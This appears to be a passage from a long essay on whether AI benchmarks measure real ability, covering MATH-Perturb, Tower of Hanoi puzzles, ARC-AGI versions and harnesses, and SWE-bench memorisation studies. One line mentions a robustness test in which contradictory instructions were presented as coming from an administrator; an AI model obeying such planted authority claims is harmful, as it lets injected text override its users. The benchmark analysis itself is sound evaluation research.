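A model could pass all these tests by learning a fixed method for each type of question. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Twelve mathematically trained PhD students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The first had a different answer but could still be solved by the original method. The second changed about as little of the text, but the original method no longer worked.

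In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the chance that the three were sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten ways to choose three in a row, so the chance is 10/120 = 1/12. In the harder version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The three still have to be in a row, but the middle one must now speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

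Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of those 10, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Small edit, same method | Small edit, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
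| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

MetaMath, a small model specialised in mathematics, had memorised a great deal. It scored 32.3% on original problems from the part of MATH that developers may use for training, but only 7.3% after the small edits. On problems from the test part, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after them. The leading models' scores fell little or not at all when the edited problems could still be solved by the same method.

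All 18 models did much worse on problems altered to require a different method, but Huang and colleagues note that these problems are also harder. They therefore read 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems whose easier versions it had solved, and attributed eight of them (40%) to a memorised method. The sample is small, so the true share could be quite different.

Comparing one model with another avoids part of this problem. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by 10 points on the original problems and by 5 on those that needed a new method. Perhaps half of its gain depended on familiar methods, though with 279 questions the difference between 10 and 5 could easily be chance. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 27 points on the originals and by 39 on the problems that needed a new method. Its score on the originals was close to the maximum, so the original test understated the improvement.

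### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic altered puzzles in a different way, by making them bigger without changing their rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including a version of the blocks world that Brooks had criticised. The best-known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

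The standard method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023, all by the same method.

The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, up to 25 times with each number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks they solved almost nothing. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting the method in the prompt didn't help. The paper concludes that the models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

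Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers had included these unsolvable versions and counted every failure against the models.

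Lawsen is right about this, and the Apple group later removed those sizes. The group added that the models it tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models fail at that size.

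Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but that version has a simple solution. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences are safe. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed at around eight disks. He thinks they chose to stop early, and cites a model that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early cannot explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically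 came at about move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen also points out that tiny error rates add up over a long answer. But if a model completes 31 moves 95% of the time and its error rate per move stays constant, it should complete 255 moves about 66% of the time. The models did much worse than that, so their error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzles.

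In his last experiment, he asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Programs for this puzzle are common online, so the result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could invent it.

Together, the replies disprove the larger river-crossing results but not the Tower of Hanoi result. Early reasoning models could state a simple method and still fail to carry it out by hand for a few hundred steps. This limits their accuracy over long tasks but doesn't show that they cannot reason. The Apple paper has no human scores, so it doesn't show how well people would do if they had to write out 255 moves without touching a disk.

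### What makes an alteration fair

Results on an altered test help explain the original score only if the alteration leaves the difficulty unchanged or someone measures the change. GSM1k's problems were matched to the originals in number of steps and size of answers. MATH-Perturb's second kind of edit deliberately made the problems harder, and larger puzzles have longer solutions even when the method is the same. The altered question must also still have a clear correct answer, which is doubtful for the question about donated muffins.

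People should also attempt both versions of each test, including medical exams with altered answer options. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people do this for GSM1k under a time limit, but so small a timed test could not have revealed a small difference in difficulty.

Researchers also need to report how much scores vary by chance, which they can measure by running the same model twice. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, found that a model that had answered correctly went wrong in 0.8% of cases after seeing the relevant clause of the guideline. Two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of answers, so the errors that seemed to come from seeing the clause could be due to chance.

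Even a fair alteration stops being useful once developers can train on the altered question. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private for this reason, and coding tests have the same problem when their questions end up in training data.

### Models in 2026

In studies from 2026, small changes in wording cause little or no drop in stronger models' accuracy, but irrelevant material still causes errors on harder problems. None of these studies reruns GSM-NoOp, GSM1k or MATH-Perturb on that year's leading models, so their results can only be compared indirectly with earlier figures.

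Golsefid (2026), *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, comes closest to a rerun of GSM-Symbolic. It expands the same 100 questions into 4,473 altered ones, though the four models it tests date from 2025 or earlier. The stronger models performed well despite rewording, typing errors and layout changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also performed well despite irrelevant sentences, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

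All four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise. They tended to calculate an answer instead of rejecting the premise. They also failed when the question came with contradictory instructions. This second test is less fair because some of those instructions were presented as coming from an administrator, and a model that followed one may still have understood the mathematics.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 unpublished graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a short irrelevant passage that changed neither the answer nor the method. Each model answered every version five times. Average accuracy fell from 58.7% to 46.4% with the passage. Thirty-seven models did worse, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot reason.

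This is better evidence than the kiwi questions because the runs were repeated and the problems were not available for training. It doesn't show how much the same passages would mislead economics students. The models also rated the problems with the irrelevant passage as easier, although they got more of them wrong. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reason for longer and do worse when irrelevant text closely resembles the question.

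Models also remain weak at long calculations without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) gave models part of a hidden logical formula and some data, and asked for the next term. Finding it requires cancelling the effect of every earlier term, so the work increases as the formula grows. Accuracy collapsed on long formulas, at shorter lengths in small models than in leading ones. It did not collapse when the models could write and run code.

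Shojaee and colleagues had refused to allow code, arguing that a mathematics teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's own work. The ban makes sense for testing whether a model can carry out many steps unaided, but it is harder to defend for judging what a system can do. Running code provides the same help on every problem, and the model still has to work out what the program should do.

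## Grid puzzles built to resist preparation (ARC-AGI)

Altering a published question can reveal how much a system relied on preparation. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to design a test on which preparation would help little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building knowledge of the task into the system or training it on unlimited examples.

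Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one person speaks passable Finnish after a month of lessons and another after ten years, a test of their Finnish won't show who learns faster. A fair test of intelligence therefore has to control for both prior knowledge and practice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

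### One puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later became known as ARC-AGI-1. He published 800 of its 1,000 puzzles and kept the rest hidden. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and use up to ten colours. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate in humans, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

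Here is a very small invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | orange, yellow, red | yellow |
| Example 2 | green, green, magenta, green, green | magenta |
| Test | blue, grey, light blue | ? |

The "after" grid always has a single cell, so the rule must pick out one colour. In Example 2, magenta is both the rarest colour and the middle one, so either rule would fit. In Example 1, each colour appears once, so only "middle" picks out yellow. The middle colour in the test row is grey, so the answer is a single grey cell.

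### Search and practice

In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition to solve the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test's third version, the winning program solved about 20% of them by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one combination turned the "before" grids into the "after" grids. In such programs, the operations might include rotating a shape or cropping the grid to one object. Fifty operations give only 127,550 chains of up to three steps, and a program can immediately check each one against the examples.

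Guessing in advance which operations would come up was therefore enough to solve about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Those guesses are the built-in knowledge Chollet wanted to control for, and their success fits Roitblat's argument that designers supply the useful part. But this kind of search failed on most of the puzzles, and it remained the dominant approach for another three years.

Language models did even worse. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run later contests, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize scored OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, at 18%. In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

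OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public training puzzles, which gave it practice without giving away any answers. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, observes that every concept in the public evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the evaluation puzzles.

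o3 therefore had more to go on than the few examples in each puzzle. Practice alone probably doesn't explain its jump, though, since the public puzzles had been online for years and earlier models could have trained on them too. The extra 12 points for 172 times the computing are harder to describe as efficient.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles kept the format but combined several rules or required the solver to work out what a symbol stood for. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, and Vakde's network scored 7%.

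High scores came much sooner on this version. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles that December by running GPT-5.2 inside its own solving procedure, for less than $8 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores for released models, shows Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest and that the best scored 91.25%. The contest's winning programs can run offline.

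ARC Prize suspects that leading models overfitted to both versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model has little left to work out during the test. As evidence of overfitting, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

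The model had evidently encountered ARC puzzles before. Measuring how much this raised its score would require comparing that score with its score on equally hard puzzles in an unfamiliar format.

### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC scores only the final grid, so a solver can get full credit with a rule the designer didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state their rules as well as produce grids. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "above and below". The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong. For comparison, they used grids and rules from people in an earlier study.

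Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with one digit for each colour. In that form, the invented puzzle above has the examples 7 4 2 → 4 and 3 3 6 3 3 → 6, and the test row is 1 5 8. On a similar puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and, if there were several, return the second smallest of them. This rule fits both invented examples and gives 5 for the test row, which is correct. But if the row were 5 1 8, the rule would still give 5, although the middle number is now 1.

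The table shows results for models that could also run Python code. The last column covers answers to puzzles that the models received as numbers and people received as pictures.

| | Correct grids, puzzles as numbers | Correct grids, puzzles as pictures | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
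| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. But if 27% of those depended on other rules, it solved at most about 55% of the puzzles in the intended way. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human share would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap may well be smaller than 20 points.

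Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that people given numbers instead of pictures might have used similar tricks. The rule a model stated may not be the one it followed, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked.

Turning the grid into numbers simplifies the task, like giving Brooks's planning program a list of objects instead of a photograph. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% with numbers to 5.6% with pictures. Brooks's argument implies such a steep drop, but the rules the models stated suggest they understood more than their grids showed. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the picture puzzles and Gemini for 23.5%, well above their shares of correct grids. A common error was misjudging the size of the grid. A grid score can therefore overstate a model's grasp of the concepts when the puzzles are given as numbers and understate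 it when they are given as pictures.

The study predates the leading models of 2026, which may rely less on such rules.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the designers chose the examples that reveal the rule, and the solver knew what it had to produce. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, provides neither. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

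ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. During development, it also ran a program that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that random play would not get past the opening level.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

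where the human figure comes from a middle-ranked player among those who finished the level. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The ratio cannot exceed 1.15, and later levels count for more.

ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

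At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on hidden games. The ARC Prize list shows what happened over the following months:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
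| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even machines able to finish the games would need more actions than people. Astra's highest-scoring run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. People received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

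Counting actions captures only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience a system needs within a game, but not how much its developer gave it beforehand.

### Whose ability a harness shows

The large scores for GPT-6 and its successors came with a change in the harness. ARC Prize originally planned to report official results only from a harness that gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It wanted to measure the model, not "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a system built for the test.

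An early experiment supported this policy. Researchers wrote harnesses after seeing three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the grid and choose moves, but the harness's benefit did not carry over to the second game.

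In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the bare harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. OpenAI switched on two general settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

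The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He still ruled out harnesses that someone had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results both from its standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and with the developer's own settings. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal:

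| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness affects which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

Some developers think the complete system is the right thing to judge. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%, and presents this as proof that system design matters as well as the model. A perfect score is weaker evidence on the public games, because ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying moves that people made.

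Whether a harness contained anything specific to the test matters more than whether one was used. Remembering one's earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task, and the human testers could do it too. A general memory setting also can't contain the rules of a hidden game. The 99.9% therefore seems a fairer measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do than the 62.7%, although the lower score shows how much the model depends on that memory. But when a hand-written strategy raises the score on one game and not on another, most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the strategy.

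Many systems fall somewhere in between. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of the rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games but decided how it should explore them, and attributes the score to many such choices.

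GPT-6 Astra did some of this work itself. ARC Prize also ran it in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. People provided the harness, but the model wrote the programs for that particular game. The winner of the 2020 contest had needed a person to write its operations.

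### A moving target or a restored difficulty

ARC Prize openly calls the gap it wants to measure a "moving target", and it announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same post as o3's success on the original. A sceptic could say that if the foundation replaces its test whenever machines pass it, it will never have to admit that they are intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence so narrowly that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

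"Moved the target" describes ARC-AGI-2 fairly well. The format stayed the same and people took ten times as long, so the puzzles were harder for everyone. But the change also removed many puzzles that a cheap method could solve, as the fall in Vakde's score from 44% to 7% suggests. It didn't remove all of them. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Faisal mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

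ARC-AGI-3 more plausibly restores a difficulty, because its designers no longer choose informative examples or state the goal. The scores suggest that this tests something new. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are only two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 one scores 72.4% and the other 2.6%. Part of that gap may come from the harness, since the list doesn't show which harness each model used.

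ARC-AGI-3 restored the difficulty, but models overcame it in less than six months. ARC-AGI-1 had remained difficult for five years before o3. The developer's settings explain only part of this faster progress. In ARC Prize's standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in eight weeks, though the two scores are comparable only if the harness stayed the same.

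Nobody had prepared the model for the particular hidden games, so the gain is hard to attribute to people simplifying each problem. OpenAI could have trained it on many invented games of the same type, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. Such training would make the gain weaker evidence of general learning, but the model would still have had to work out the rules and goal of each hidden game itself.

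ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no randomness, so people have still decided a lot about the task before the model starts. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, is meant to include tasks that require inventing new ideas.

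## Repairing software in SWE-bench

SWE-bench uses problems that programmers reported and fixed in real software, whereas ARC Prize invented its games for a test. An AI system gets the report and the program's code, and must change the code to fix the problem. The best score was about 2% when the benchmark came out in 2023. By early 2026 it was 80.9% on a filtered version, and AI companies were citing such scores as evidence that their models could program.

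### From a bug report to a test item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, began with about 90,000 changes that people had proposed to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers selected changes that the project's maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that altered the project's tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program behaves correctly. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 items.

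OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of the smallest repairs. Django, a toolkit for building websites, checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with a line break at the end. The accepted fix changed two lines of code, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

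The AI system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. The grader applies the system's change and runs the tests that used to fail, plus others that used to pass and still should. The system gets credit only if all of them pass.

Most items are larger than the Django one. On average, a report has 195 words, a program has 438,000 lines of code, and an accepted fix adds or removes 33 lines.

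| Version | Items | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | The original set |
| Lite | 300 | Self-contained bug fixes, cheaper to run |
| Verified | 500 | Programmers screened out unclear reports and unfair tests |
| Pro | 731 public | Longer tasks from larger and more complex projects |

### What the programmer no longer has to do

People have already done much of the work before a bug becomes a SWE-bench task. Someone noticed and described the problem, the maintainers agreed it was worth fixing, and someone fixed it, so a solution exists. The benchmark's designers also got the old version of the program running. The system doesn't have to choose which problem to work on, ask the person who reported the bug what they meant, or get a reviewer's approval.

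To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 items, three per item, and kept 500. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that this also removed unclear items that a programmer could have solved with more context. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of the remaining items within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. These estimates may be optimistic. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four of the "15-minute" bugs, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

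Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and 87% of the items are bug fixes. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% need changes to only one file, and GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the items it solved.

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) found the exact fix in 4.3% of the reports in SWE-bench Lite, though another 5% contained a wrong fix and 10% lacked essential information. Brand and Denain don't count suggested fixes as a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest one.

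A good programmer given the same report and code would still have to find the fault and repair it, so SWE-bench is unlike Brooks's banana puzzle, which becomes trivial once someone has written it down. Jimenez and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty lay in finding the code to change. Claude 2, the best model on the benchmark in 2023, failed on most items even when it was shown where to make the change. It solved 1.96% of the items when a search program chose which files it saw, 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the accepted fix had changed, and 5.9% when they hid everything in those files except the changed lines and their surroundings.

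### Shorter requests

People who use coding tools rarely write reports as complete as SWE-bench's. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) collected 718 opening requests that programmers typed to AI agents. In 88% of them, the programmer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Only 7% of the reports in Verified and Pro were that sparse.

The researchers then cut 381 benchmark reports down to match the real requests and reworded them in the same casual style. They left the code and hidden tests unchanged. All seven models they tested did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

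In further tests with four of the models, neither casual wording nor leaving out the steps that reproduce a bug consistently changed scores. Leaving out what the program should have done lowered scores by 8 points on average. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Spandan Garg of Microsoft and two colleagues, had already rewritten items as user-style requests, but it changed several features of a report at once, so it could not separate their effects.

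Part of the 8-point loss may come from the grading. The hidden tests still require the behaviour described in the original report, so a model can make a sensible repair to a vague request and fail because it guessed a different intention. A programmer would often ask what was intended, but the models could not. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the short versions, so the drop doesn't show that models cope with vagueness worse than programmers do.

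Complete reports raised every model's score but narrowed the strongest model's lead over the weakest only from 19.8 points to 15.8, so the completeness of reports explains little of the difference between models. The test didn't include the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Interfaces, pipelines and a hundred lines of code

A model needs a harness to search a program, edit its files and run it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model the same and changed its tools to measure how much the harness contributed. They designed commands to suit GPT-4 Turbo after watching it struggle on practice items. Their file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and their editor rejects any change that would introduce a serious syntax error.

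| What GPT-4 Turbo had to work with | Solved, out of 300 (Lite) |
|---|---|
| Files chosen by a search program, one attempt | 2.7% |
| Plain command line, no worked example | 7.3% |
| Plain command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without its editor | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent showing search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent without special search commands | 15.7% |
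| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |

Yang and colleagues advertise a gain of 10.7 points over the command line without a worked example. Over the command line with one, the gain is 7 points, which is still more than a third of the final score. People achieved this gain by redesigning the tools while the model stayed the same. With 300 items, the differences of two or three points in the table could be chance.

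The oddest result came from the search tool. It showed matches one at a time, as editors made for people do, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context. The model did better with no special search tool. The designers' main contribution was to work around behavior like this.

Xia and colleagues went further and took most of the decisions away from the model. An agent chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one. Agentless, their system, follows the same plan for every bug:

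1. The model sees the names of the program's files and picks suspicious ones. A text search adds others.
2. It sees an outline of those files and picks the relevant parts.
3. It reads those parts and picks the places to change.
4. It writes 40 candidate repairs, and also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug.
5. Ordinary software runs the tests, discards the candidates that do worst and submits the most common repair among the rest.

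With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per item, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Several commercial systems did better than Agentless, the best at 43.0%, but no open-source agent did. Agentless had the advantage of choosing among 40 repairs, so the comparison doesn't only test a fixed plan against letting the model choose its own steps. Still, it suggests that letting a 2024 model direct its own work added little, and that much of an agent's score could come from the familiar procedure of finding a fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

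The model had to work out what was wrong with each program. People supplied the strategy, which seems to support Roitblat, but that strategy was the same for all 300 bugs and could not contain the answer to any of them.

Harnesses continued to matter in 2025. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% on Verified with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain's other examples don't support their conclusion that the harness matters as much as the model. GPT-4o scored 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% and 70.2%, so Claude's lower score was 29 points above GPT-4o's higher one.

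Newer models need much less help. The SWE-agent team later wrote a simpler harness, with a core of about 100 lines of Python, that gives models a command line and no special tools. The SWE-bench website uses it to compare models on equal terms. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the project's own description, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% on Verified with this harness. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of Lite with a similar command line. Verified and Lite are different sets of tasks, so the gain is not exactly 63 points, but a difference in difficulty could not plausibly explain most of it.

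Sutton's account predicts that hand-built help will shrink while scores rise, as happened here. Brooks would check whether that help had moved into the training data. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 practice items from 37 other Python projects along with the benchmark, and developers can easily make more. Such practice is less suspect than practice on grid puzzles, because repairing real bugs is a large part of the job the test is meant to measure. The scores would be weaker evidence of capability if the models had seen the actual bugs in the test.

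### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used input ablation to look for such memories. They gave ten models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Where the reports came from | All reports | Reports that mention no file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 70% |
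| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer reports, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The last row gives a baseline. o3 could name the right file more than half the time in projects outside the benchmark, which suggests that a good report and a general knowledge of popular software are often enough to identify the file. A Django maintainer could probably also say from memory where the username rule is, and knowing the program that well makes a programmer better at the job.

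The 17-point drop from Verified to mostly newer reports on the same projects is harder to explain by general knowledge. Liang and colleagues attribute it to memory of the particular items. The newer bugs might also be harder to locate, or involve files that didn't exist when the model was trained. In another experiment, models saw only the code before a changed section and had to write what came next. For 31.6% of Verified's items, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section of the accepted fix exactly. Some fixes are so short that a model could guess them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for only 12.1% of items.

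Naming a file is also very different from repairing it, so these results don't show how much memory adds to a score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to showing this by modifying the tasks. They kept each bug but disguised the program around it. They used software to rename the program's parts consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and to shuffle code where order didn't matter. They used a model to reword the bug report and rewrite the code near the bug so that it did the same thing in a different way. They then checked that the tests that had passed still did and that the bug remained.

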